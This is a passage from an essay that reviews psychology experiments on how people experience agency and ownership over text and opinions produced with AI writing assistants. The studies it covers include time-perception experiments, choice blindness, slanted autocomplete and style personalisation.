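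The way people give a command also matters. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants produced a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, which a sensor detected. Binding was stronger when they tapped their arm. Limerick and colleagues suggest that feeling the tap in the arm as well as the finger may have given participants extra cues to agency. The critics could attribute the stronger binding to the same sensations without invoking agency. Other work suggests that spoken commands reduce the sense of agency, so dictating an instruction may feel different from typing it.

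People may also share agency less readily with a computer than with a person. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, two people rested their fingers on the same space bar, and when one began to press it, the other joined in. Both showed binding between the press and the tone that followed, although only the person who started the press reported being responsible. When the partner was a computer, Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding, but participants still judged that they had caused the tone if the experimenters told them they had.

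### A key, a spoken command and a moving ghost

Didion and colleagues ran two online studies in which a computer, rather than another person, carried out the participant's instruction. They asked whether people feel agency for the computer's response, the final outcome, or both.

In Didion and colleagues' Study 1, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Each participant completed 120 trials and, on each one, estimated the length of one of the time gaps between these events. The researchers analysed data from 35 of the 36 participants.

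The procedure had two weaknesses as a model of ordinary computer use. The voice responded to the beep rather than directly to the keypress, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. In Study 2, Didion and colleagues removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a small ghost moved left or right and collected or lost ten points. Participants again chose the direction with an arrow key or left it to the computer by pressing the space bar. The analysis included 47 of 50 participants.

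| Gap that participants estimated | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keypress to beep | Below zero (binding) | No beep |
| Beep to spoken command | No significant difference from zero | No beep |
| Keypress to spoken command | Not measured | −42 ms (binding) |
| Spoken command to movement | Above zero | +31 ms, not significantly different from zero |

In Study 1, binding occurred for the participant's own keypress and the beep, but not for the computer's command or the final movement. In Study 2, where the computer responded directly to the keypress, binding occurred for its command but still not for the outcome. Choosing the direction did not significantly affect the time estimates in either study.

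Choosing the direction did affect what people said. After 18 trials in Study 2, participants rated how far they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). They mostly credited themselves when they had chosen the direction, but mostly did not after pressing the space bar, whether the ghost had won or lost points. The ghost never moved until they pressed something, so in one sense they caused every movement, but they seem to have taken the question to be about who chose the direction.

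Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the outcome, though they still judged that they had caused the outcome when their command was specific. The conclusion about judgement is based on what participants reported, but the conclusion about feeling is weaker.

The figures of −42 and +31 milliseconds are residuals from an ordinary regression, so they average zero over all the trials that go into it. If they average below zero for one gap, they must average above zero for another. The figures are good evidence that participants judged the two gaps differently, by more than 70 milliseconds, but zero does not mark the point at which agency disappears. However, Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors in Study 1 followed a similar pattern.

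The other reason is that the two gaps also differ in how they begin. The gap that showed binding began with the participant's own finger movement, while the outcome gap ran from a voice to a moving picture, neither of which participants produced with their bodies at that moment. Kong and colleagues found that people estimate the interval between two outside events as longer than one that begins with their own finger moving, even when somebody else moves the finger. Their account would predict much the same pattern as Study 2, whatever participants felt about the ghost. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could have participants estimate the whole gap from their keypress to the final movement, and compare those estimates with ones for an equally long and predictable gap that begins when somebody else pushes their finger down.

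### From a keypress to a prompt

As in Study 2, a person who sends a prompt gives a command, the computer responds, and something happens as a result. The tenant's instruction about Thursday works like an arrow key, because she chose what the email should say. On the cost of the plumber, her prompt works like the space bar, because she set the assistant going but it chose what to say. If the finding about judgement carries over, she will say that she caused the refusal but not the offer, although both went out in the same email. One prompt can be specific about one sentence and leave another open, whereas each command in the game had a single outcome.

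The time estimates carry over less well. Every gap in the two studies lasted less than a second, while a draft may take many seconds and an agent may send a message hours after the person's last instruction. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues note that when an effect comes more than about four seconds after an action, people's time estimates no longer reflect changes in agency. For slow or delayed replies, researchers will probably have to rely on explicit questions.

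The computer in the game also did exactly what participants chose, and the only words it used were directions, so participants had no text to read, misunderstand or disagree with. An assistant has to interpret its instructions, so "be friendly about it" could lead to a warmer greeting or to an offer of money. We can't tell from the studies whether the tenant would trace that offer back to her request for friendliness. Didion and colleagues say their results may not apply to personal agents.

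The studies also leave out specific commands that turn out badly. Participants who could choose the direction collected points on more than 99% of trials, and Didion and colleagues dropped the few remaining trials from the analysis. Yet whether a person accepts that she caused a result matters most when the result is bad, as when the tenant asks for Tuesday and then finds she has to work that day. People may distance themselves from such results. In *It’s Not My Fault*, binding was weaker when an action lost money than when it won money or did neither. That experiment measured timing, so it doesn't show whether people would also deny having caused the loss.

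Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage people to reflect on their instructions, since people may not feel agency over the outcome. Neither study tested this recommendation, because no participant had to pause or think about responsibility before acting. The results suggest that if the tenant had written only "deal with this", she might judge that she caused very little of the email, though she would still be answerable for it.

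## How words and opinions from outside come to seem one's own

In the experiments with arrow keys and ghosts, participants knew which part of the work the computer had done. Other psychologists have hidden the outside contribution and then asked people what they had typed, said or chosen. Many participants claimed as their own something that a machine or an experimenter had supplied. The early experiments did not involve AI, but they are relevant to drafting tools that correct, complete or rephrase a sentence while someone is typing it.

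### Typing errors that a computer hid or invented

In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump of Vanderbilt University published three experiments on skilled typists. In the first, 22 typists copied 600 words, one at a time, and saw their typing appear below each word. The program secretly corrected about 45% of their errors before the word reached the screen, and it inserted an error on about 6% of trials.

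*Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* (Yong, 2010) describes an experiment by Logan and Crump in which a program corrected some typing errors and inserted others. Typists slowed down after making an error, even if the program had corrected it, but not after an inserted one. When questioned afterwards, however, the vast majority went by what was on the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and accepting the inserted errors as their own. When asked whether the computer might have fixed some words, around 20% still had not noticed anything unusual.

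Logan and Crump explain this with two feedback loops. The outer loop produces the words to type and checks on the screen whether they came out as intended. The inner loop turns each word into finger movements and checks the feedback from the fingers. The inner loop detects a slip that does not show on the screen, but it works largely outside awareness, so it slows the hands without changing what the typist believes.

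In the second experiment, 24 typists judged after every word whether they had typed it correctly.

| What the typist did | What the screen showed | What the typist said | What the fingers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an error | The correct word | Took credit about 90% of the time | Slowed down |
| Typed correctly | An inserted error | Took the blame about 70% of the time | Did not slow down |

Before the third experiment, Logan and Crump told the typists what the program would do and asked them to tell real results from altered ones. The typists now spotted inserted errors well, but they were as likely to take credit for a corrected error as to notice the correction. The two-loop theory can explain this difference, because an inserted error gives the outer loop a mismatch to detect, while a corrected word looks exactly as the typist intended.

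The experiments used skilled typists, and the inner loop may be less reliable in other people. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* concludes that it is less finely tuned in people with their own typing style than in those who use all ten fingers. More importantly, the typists always knew which word they were trying to type. They took credit for a word they had meant to produce, much as someone who types "Tuedsay" and sees "Tuesday" can fairly say that she wrote it. A person who asks for a whole draft does not have each word in mind beforehand.

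### Hearing oneself say a different word

Speech allows a stricter test, because an experimenter can change the meaning of what people seem to have said. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to do this in real time. Participants took a Stroop test, in which they see the name of one colour printed in another and must name the colour of the print. They wore sound-isolating headsets that played their own voices back to them. From a hidden control room, the experimenters recorded some of the participants' colour words. Later, when a participant said a different word, a computer program blocked it and played the recording at the same moment. Someone who saw "gray" in green letters would correctly say "green" but hear herself say "gray". The substitution works better in Swedish, the language of the experiment,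 where the words are *grön* and *grå*.

When the timing was ideal, participants missed more than two thirds of the exchanges, and in a large proportion of those cases they felt they had said the inserted word themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the comparator model, which predicts that a word so different from the intended one will seem to come from outside. Lind and colleagues propose that speakers often begin with only a rough idea of what they want to say, and learn exactly what they have said partly by listening to themselves.

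The evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure suggests. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* cites another count, in which participants detected about 73% of the exchanges. Both counts could be correct if people notice badly timed exchanges much more often than well-timed ones. The same article points out that the Stroop test is demanding and may have left participants with less attention for catching errors. The test also makes the substitution unusually believable, because reading out the printed word is the mistake it provokes. A participant who heard "gray" had good reason to think she had slipped. She would have less reason to believe that she had accidentally offered to pay half of a plumber's bill.

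### Defending an answer one never gave

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues have studied whether people notice when someone swaps what they chose for an alternative. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes their first experiment, from 2005, in which participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then showed them the chosen photograph again and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials secretly substituted the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many went on to explain a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

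Preferring one stranger's face to another commits a person to little, so the group moved on to moral and political opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave participants a paper survey that used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers, then asked them to explain their views. Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to detect at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

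In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues report altering voters' answers to a survey during a close Swedish election. The survey covered issues that divided the two main coalitions, and the altered answers put each voter in the opposite political camp. Voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote after reasoning about the altered answers. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports a milder effect in the United States, where false feedback about people's survey answers made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment.

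However, the replication in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that some trace of the original answer remained.

A recent version used AI-written text. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to read pairs of chatbot replies and choose the better one, a task AI companies use to collect training data. They then had to justify each choice on a new page. On four trials per person, that page showed the rejected reply, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants detected 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

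One participant compared two replies explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star and selected the one that traced the name to the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then displayed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply as "specific and accurate" and repeated its claim about brightness.

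However, people who don't object to a swapped answer may still have noticed it. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some form of awareness. Nine people described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had reported no swaps during the task. Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice rather than the reply in front of them. Whether people noticed hardly matters to a company that collects only the labels, but it matters for felt authorship, because someone who goes along with a swapped answer to avoid a fuss has not taken it for her own.

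The swaps also worked best on text that people had little stake in, and the page gave them a false record of their choice. An ordinary drafting tool does not label the offer to share the cost as the tenant's own writing. The narrower finding that still applies is that a person can give sensible, detailed reasons for a text moments after seeing it, even if those reasons played no part in her choosing it.

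### A free choice of a forced card

Magicians use a technique called forcing to influence a choice before or while a person makes it. The magician leads a spectator to a particular card or number while she believes that she chose it freely. In one simple force, the magician lays down two cards and asks the spectator to point to one. If she points to the card he wants, he tells her to keep it. If she points to the other, he discards it, so she ends up with the same card whichever one she points to.

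*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) uses forcing to separate three beliefs that people tend to treat as one: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". In the two-card force, the spectator did decide where to point. She could also have pointed elsewhere, though it would have made no difference, but she is wrong to think that nobody guided her. In experiments that Toida cites, people still felt that they chose freely under several kinds of forcing. Toida's paper itself is theoretical.

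A drafting tool could create the same situation without anyone intending it, for example by giving the tenant a choice of three replies that differ in tone but all include the offer to share the cost.

### Writing the words and crediting someone else

People can also make the opposite mistake of failing to recognise their own words. Facilitated communication spread through schools and care homes in the early 1990s as a method for people with autism and other disabilities who could not speak. A facilitator supported the person's hand or arm over a keyboard. This often produced fluent sentences, sometimes from people nobody had known could read. Facilitators believed that they were only steadying the hand.

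Controlled tests showed that the facilitators were writing the messages. In a study that Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published in 1993, twelve people with autism typed the names of pictures with the help of their usual facilitators. Neither partner could see the other's picture, and the two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. When they differed, the disabled person never typed the name of the picture that only he or she had seen, and the typed answers often named the one that the facilitator had seen. Other controlled studies reached the same conclusion.

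Daniel Wegner, Valerie Fuller and Betsy Sparrow reproduced the mistake in the laboratory in "Clever Hands" (2003). The title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around it. Participants had to answer yes-or-no questions on behalf of a partner by sensing slight movements in the partner's fingers and pressing the key the partner seemed to want. They believed the partner could hear the questions, but the partner was a confederate who heard none of them. Participants answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance, so the knowledge must have been their own. Yet they credited the partner with a substantial share of the influence over the answers. When asked to answer at random, people still tended to press the correct key for easy questions.

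Wegner's theory fits both kinds of mistake. The typists saw a word that matched their intention and saw no other possible source for it. The facilitators could see another possible source, the person whose hand they were holding, and strongly believed that this person was the one speaking. Someone who works with an AI assistant could make the same mistake as the facilitators. If the tenant dictated the refusal of Thursday almost word for word, she might still remember it as something the software wrote, because she thinks of the software as the writer.

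### Does a slanted draft change the writer's mind?

A machine-written draft might change what the writer believes, and she could then sincerely say that it expresses her opinion. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3 that leaned for or against social media. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the slant. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described the writer's experience as "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

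The same group has since tested whether the result depends on the model or the topic, and whether learning new arguments explains it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions had a weaker effect, so the arguments themselves probably don't account for the whole shift.

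Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. These participants may have differed from the others in other ways, but the result suggests that refusing the text does not guarantee protection from its influence. The second experiment used GPT-4, measured opinions weeks before the task and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again shifted towards the position the model's suggestions favoured. Neither a warning before the task nor an explanation after it reduced the shift.

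In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions. The model's suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often while she was working out what to say next. She then considered whether she agreed with the suggestion instead of what she herself thought. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another disagreed with a suggestion and argued against it, so ended up writing about the topic the model had raised.

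Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One denied being influenced because they had rejected some of the suggestions. But writers had no say over which ideas the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that writers with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with a favourable one wrote more about global connections. The topics of the suggestions predicted the topics of the essays even after the researchers accounted for the text that writers had accepted directly.

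Participants in these experiments wrote on assigned topics with a deliberately slanted assistant. A much larger field experiment suggests that ordinary use may be quite different. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed some participants' chatbots to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

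| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The estimate of 1 percentage point is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The shift was small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it do so. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because even among people who saw the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and participants whose conversations offered more openings were not persuaded more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be a weak form of persuasion.

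The autocomplete experiments found a shift about as large as the one from the open conversation, nearly half a point on a five-point scale, although the topics and questions differed. The most likely explanation is that writing on a set topic keeps the person's attention on it. In a side experiment that supports this, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot told to present it favourably, and compared them with people whose chatbot was told to be balanced. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later.

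Someone who asks for a draft about basic income has likewise chosen the topic, so a drafting tool's slant can appear in the first draft. The tool could have more influence on that message than the covert chatbot had in eight weeks. Over a year of ordinary email, it might have very little influence, because few emails are about contested policies. None of these experiments tested this directly by following people who used a slanted assistant for their own correspondence.

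Warnings may sometimes work. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and this made it less persuasive to them. These participants were arguing with a chatbot that was openly trying to change their minds. A writer looking for her next sentence may be less inclined to treat a machine's suggestion as an opponent's argument.

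### When the draft produces the agreement

Endorsement works best as a test of real ownership when the writer already has a view to compare with the draft. If she got her view from the draft, the two will match, but the match is little evidence of whether she would have reached the same view without it.

Even people who already have a view readily approve drafts. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs of opinion on political proposals. An AI model then produced another version of each paragraph from the writer's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full text, and the writer had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers made changes only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own, and in just over half of those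 they said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers who did not know which version was which rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI version than when they read the writers' own paragraphs. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up experiment, warning writers that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. The AI version may sometimes have corrected a paragraph that undersold the writer's view, and 4.5 points is not a large difference. Still, many writers approved a text that gave an impression they objected to in principle.

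AI help can also weaken a position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues report that essays on whether money leads to happiness were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral when people used AI heavily. Participants chose how much to use it, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most. A separate test in the paper avoids this problem because the models revised essays that students had already written in 2021. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the comparison. A student who skimmed the result for spelling mistakes could easily have approved it.

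An opinion can be one's own even if a draft prompted it. People get most of their opinions from parents, friends, newspapers and books, and nobody thinks a voter must disown a view because a good article persuaded her. Toida observes that if any outside influence were enough to remove agency from a choice, almost no choice would have any. The opinion's origin matters less than whether the person agrees for reasons she has considered, and whether she would still agree if she saw what the draft had left out.

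The writer who accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong" could have honestly agreed with every sentence about harassment or fake news, and every sentence could have been true, yet the whole essay could still have judged social media more harshly than the writer intended. Asking for reasons only partly helps, because the choice blindness experiments showed that people can give reasons for a position they did not choose. Fluent reasons are therefore poor evidence that someone already held the view. They can still be good reasons, and a person who examines them and finds that they hold up can defend the position from then on.

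Suppose the tenant had noticed the offer to share the plumber's bill, thought "that seems fair" and pressed Send. She would have met all the conditions for real ownership of the offer, even though she had not considered paying anything until she read the draft. But if she later learned that her lease makes the landlord responsible for repairs, or that the assistant adds a similar offer to most of its letters, she might find she had agreed only because the sentence was already there.

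## What makes an AI draft feel like one's own writing

A person can agree with every sentence of a draft and still feel that somebody else wrote it. Psychological ownership, the feeling that the text is "mine", depends less on what the text says than on the person's history with it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks argue that people come to feel a thing is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it closely and investing themselves in it. An employee who arranges her desk as she likes, knows what is in every drawer and has worked at it for ten years will probably think of it as hers.

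Someone who writes her own letter naturally picks the words, knows them because she picked them, and spends time and thought on them. The tenant did less of each with the AI-drafted email to her landlord. She could have changed any word but changed only the day. She may have skimmed the offer to share the plumber's bill, and the email took her perhaps a minute.

Experiments rarely separate control, knowledge and investment. Writing a longer instruction to an assistant takes more effort, but it also gives the writer more control over the draft and more knowledge of what is in it. An effect that a study seems to show for effort may therefore be partly due to control.

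### How much the person puts in

The first experiments on this question used models that are now several generations old. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked 31 people to produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, such as boy, boat and cat. Each participant wrote one story unaided and had GPT-3.5 write three others from prompts of different lengths. For each machine-written story, participants submitted one prompt, watched the story appear and moved on. They rated their ownership of each story, their responsibility for it, their personal connection to it and their emotional connection to it. Joshi and Vogel averaged these four ratings into one score.

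| How the participant produced the story | Average time | Effort (1–7) | Psychological ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 5.3 minutes | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.9 minutes | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 8.4 minutes | 3.94 | 4.57 |
| Writing it unaided | 9.5 minutes | 4.35 | 6.29 |

Longer prompts made the AI drafts feel more like participants' own writing. Participants used the extra words mostly to add plot, and their comments suggest that this brought the story closer to the one they had in mind. One said that with more words, ChatGPT produced "a story that is almost the same as mine".

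However, effort alone does not easily explain the last two rows. Participants who wrote the longest prompts typed about as much as those who wrote the story themselves, and their ratings of effort did not differ significantly, yet their ownership scores were 1.7 points lower. In a second experiment, 34 new participants each had to write one prompt of 200 to 250 words, longer than the story itself. Ownership of the resulting stories averaged about 4.5, compared with 6.2 for unaided writing. These participants had in effect written a story, but a machine then replaced it with another version, so they no longer controlled the final wording.

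*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) again found that people felt more ownership of stories when they wrote longer prompts. But the score in the 2024 experiments combines feelings of ownership and responsibility, so we can't use it to tell whether people who feel that a story is theirs also feel more responsible for it.

### Who decides what goes in

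A writer who takes suggestions one at a time has more to decide than one who receives a finished story. For *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) recruited 131 people through a university health system in the United States. Each wrote three argumentative pieces of at least 250 words: one without help, one with GPT-3 suggesting the next sentence, and one with GPT-3 suggesting the next paragraph. Five suggestions appeared only when the writer pressed a key, and the writer could choose one, edit it or dismiss them all.

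Writers rated their ownership of the unaided pieces at about 19 on a 20-point scale. Their ratings were 3.66 points lower with sentence suggestions and 5.65 points lower with paragraph suggestions. They reported no significant change in workload, so a lighter workload doesn't explain the drop. Poor quality doesn't explain it either, because independent raters scored the pieces written with paragraph suggestions slightly higher than the unaided ones. The wording of the survey question may have exaggerated the drop, since it began with "You collaborated with an AI on this task".

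Making even a small decision can help writers feel that a text is theirs. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in which writers felt more ownership when they had to accept each suggestion than when the software inserted it automatically. They also describe a tool that suggested metaphors to poets. The poets felt less ownership of their poems when they used it, especially when the suggestions were very good.

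Studies from 2026 found similar results, though they are less controlled. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with generative AI, groups the students by how they worked. Those who led the writing themselves reported more ownership than those who collaborated closely with the model or had it generate the whole essay. These students chose how to work, so those who took the lead may have already cared more about their essays. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), students with limited access to a model felt more ownership than students with unlimited access. Only a quarter of the unlimited group would have submitted the essay as their own work, and the rest were unsure.

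People who use AI at work describe a similar difference between deciding and approving. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), respondents described one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. One wrote about the second task, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Some found that even bad output gave them something to react against. "It helped me understand what I didn't want," said one, who felt more ownership because the AI had failed.

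The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from highly educated, heavy users of AI whom the researchers reached through their own networks and social media. Respondents also chose the tasks. They often disowned chores they had never wanted to do, such as routine emails, so the task itself may explain part of the difference. A tenant who resents having to write to her landlord might feel little ownership of the reply even if she wrote every word herself.

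### Knowing what the text says

Close knowledge is the easiest of the three to lose without noticing, because a finished draft looks the same whether or not anyone has read it carefully. The best-known evidence comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people, mostly students, as they wrote short essays. The participants were split into three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each. Interviewers then asked about the essays.

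*Your Brain on ChatGPT* reports that ownership was lowest in the ChatGPT group, but the pattern is less clear in the session-by-session answers. This table shows how many of the 18 people in each group claimed full ownership of their essay.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Search engine | 6 | 14 | 17 |
| No tools | 16 | 17 | 18 |

In the first session, more people claimed full ownership after using ChatGPT than after using a search engine. But only the ChatGPT group included people who claimed no ownership, three in the first session and one in the third.

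It is also unclear whether these answers are about feelings. The interviewers asked people in the two groups that used tools how much of the essay came from ChatGPT or the internet and "how much was yours". Someone who pasted in half an essay could answer "50%" simply to report what she did. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make this objection in their comment on the study, saying that the groups may have differed in what they had written rather than in what they felt. They also calculate that a design like this would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

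The interviewers also asked participants to quote a sentence from their essay. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not do so correctly, compared with two people in each of the other groups. Since nine ChatGPT users claimed full ownership, at least six of them must have claimed full ownership of an essay they could not quote correctly (9 + 15 − 18 = 6). So people do not seem to need to know an essay's wording closely to claim it as their own.

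The gap narrowed once participants knew the question was coming. Four ChatGPT users failed in the second session and six in the third, against two in each of the other groups both times. This suggests that people can learn the wording of an AI-assisted text when they have a reason to. Stanković and colleagues add that quoting one sentence is a poor test of understanding. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been more informative, but Kosmyna and colleagues did not report the results. The gist matters more than the wording for the tenant, who could stand behind her email without being able to recite it, as long as she knew it offered money.

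People may disown a text altogether when they cannot understand it. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents had used AI to write computer code and did not understand much of it. "I don't even feel responsible for it," this person said, and expected to be annoyed if they ever had to fix it.

### Sounding like oneself

People often reject a draft because of its style, even when they accept its content. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents complained that "AI emails sound very vanilla". In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who had a model generate much of their text were more likely to say that the result was not in their voice. Those participants had chosen to rely on the model, and 12 of the 55 people with access to it chose not to use it for their essay at all. If software could imitate a writer's style, a draft might feel more like her own without her writing more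 of it.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested this with 176 people, who each completed three workplace writing tasks of at least 200 words, in varying order. They had no AI help with an email proposing a business partnership. For a proposal for a new product feature, they could ask GPT-4o to suggest the next sentence. For a cover letter, the suggestions came from the same model under the name "Emma", presented as a coach for style and tone. In both assisted tasks, the suggestion appeared in grey, and the writer could accept it or keep typing.

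Half the participants also supplied a sample of their earlier writing. The model summarised the sample's style in five points, on features such as tone, sentence structure and word choice. The software then added this summary to the instructions for generating each suggestion. The other half received ordinary suggestions.

Zhang and colleagues measured ownership with much the same four ratings as Joshi and Vogel. The table shows how many points lower ownership was than for the unaided email, on a 7-point scale.

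| Participants | Proposal with plain suggestions | Cover letter with "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Without personalisation | −1.15 | −1.23 |
| With personalisation | −0.91 | −0.47 |

Each kind of help went with a different kind of writing, so the top row does not prove that AI lowered ownership. Nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter unaided. People may feel less attached to a proposal for an invented company than to an email, whoever writes it. For the same reason, the figures cannot show whether presenting the software as a coach made a difference.

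In the older experiment by Dhillon and colleagues, participants wrote the same kind of argumentative piece with and without AI. Their ratings fell with sentence suggestions by about 1.2 points when converted roughly to a 7-point scale (3.66 × 6/19). The drop in the newer study was similar, which makes it more likely that the suggestions caused most of it, though the type of writing could still have contributed.

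Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for personalisation, assigning people to it at random and giving both groups the same tasks. They report that it raised ownership by 0.43 points on average across all three tasks, including the email, for which nobody received suggestions. The difference was 0.10 points for the email, 0.34 for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter, and only the last was statistically significant. The benefit therefore came mainly from the cover letter, where the writer has to present herself to a stranger and may care most about sounding like herself.

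The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.001 implies. The standard errors in the paper's tables appear to treat all 528 ratings as independent, although each person gave three. A person who rates her ownership highly on one task will probably do so on the others, so the ratings provide less information about the difference between the two halves than 528 independent ratings would. The people in the personalised half had also provided a sample of their own writing, which may have made them feel more invested in the suggestions or more inclined to hear their own voice in them.

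Participants in the personalised half felt more ownership of the result, but not because they wrote more of it themselves. Accepted suggestions made up nearly a third of the text in the assisted tasks, and personalisation raised that share by about five percentage points. Personalisation had no reliable effect on workload, the number of edits or raters' judgements of the text's quality.

Personalisation can increase the feeling of ownership without increasing real ownership. Suppose the tenant's assistant learned her style and replaced "I would be happy to discuss sharing the cost" with "happy to chip in for the plumber!" The offer would sound more like her, and she might be less likely to stop and consider it. But she would know no more about what she was agreeing to and would have no better reason to agree. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether personalised suggestions make people check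 less, but the higher acceptance rate makes this worth testing.

Imitating a style can also go wrong. One participant's sample was a short story about the joy of gardening, and the resulting cover letter contained the phrase "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes" in a sentence about a software tool. People write differently to an employer, a landlord and a friend, and a single sample captures only one of those styles.

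### How much of a writer's style survives

Software can measure how much a text sounds like its writer, though this is also partly a matter of opinion. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs to recognise authors from habits such as word choice, sentence rhythm and punctuation. They had AI models rewrite messages that people had written before such models existed, and checked how often the programs could still identify the author. Their measure is the programs' accuracy on the original messages minus their accuracy on the rewritten ones.

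The program most sensitive to style identified the writer of 81.5% of personal blog posts by 50 authors, but only 15% after a model had rewritten the posts to make them clearer and more professional. On workplace emails from 20 people, rewriting reduced its accuracy from 71% to 19%. Giving the program more text from each person didn't restore its accuracy. With eight original blog posts from each of 20 writers, it identified every writer, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about half.

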